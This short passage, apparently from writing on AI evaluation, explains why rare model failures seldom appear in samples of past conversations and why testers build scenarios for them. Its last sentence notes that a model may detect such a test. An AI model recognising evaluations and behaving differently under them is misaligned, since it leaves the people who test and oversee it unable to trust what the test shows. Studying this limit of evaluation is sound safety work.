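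Past conversations are not enough to establish how a model behaves in a situation they rarely or never contain. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To see it more often, a tester has to construct the situation, and the model may then detect the test.
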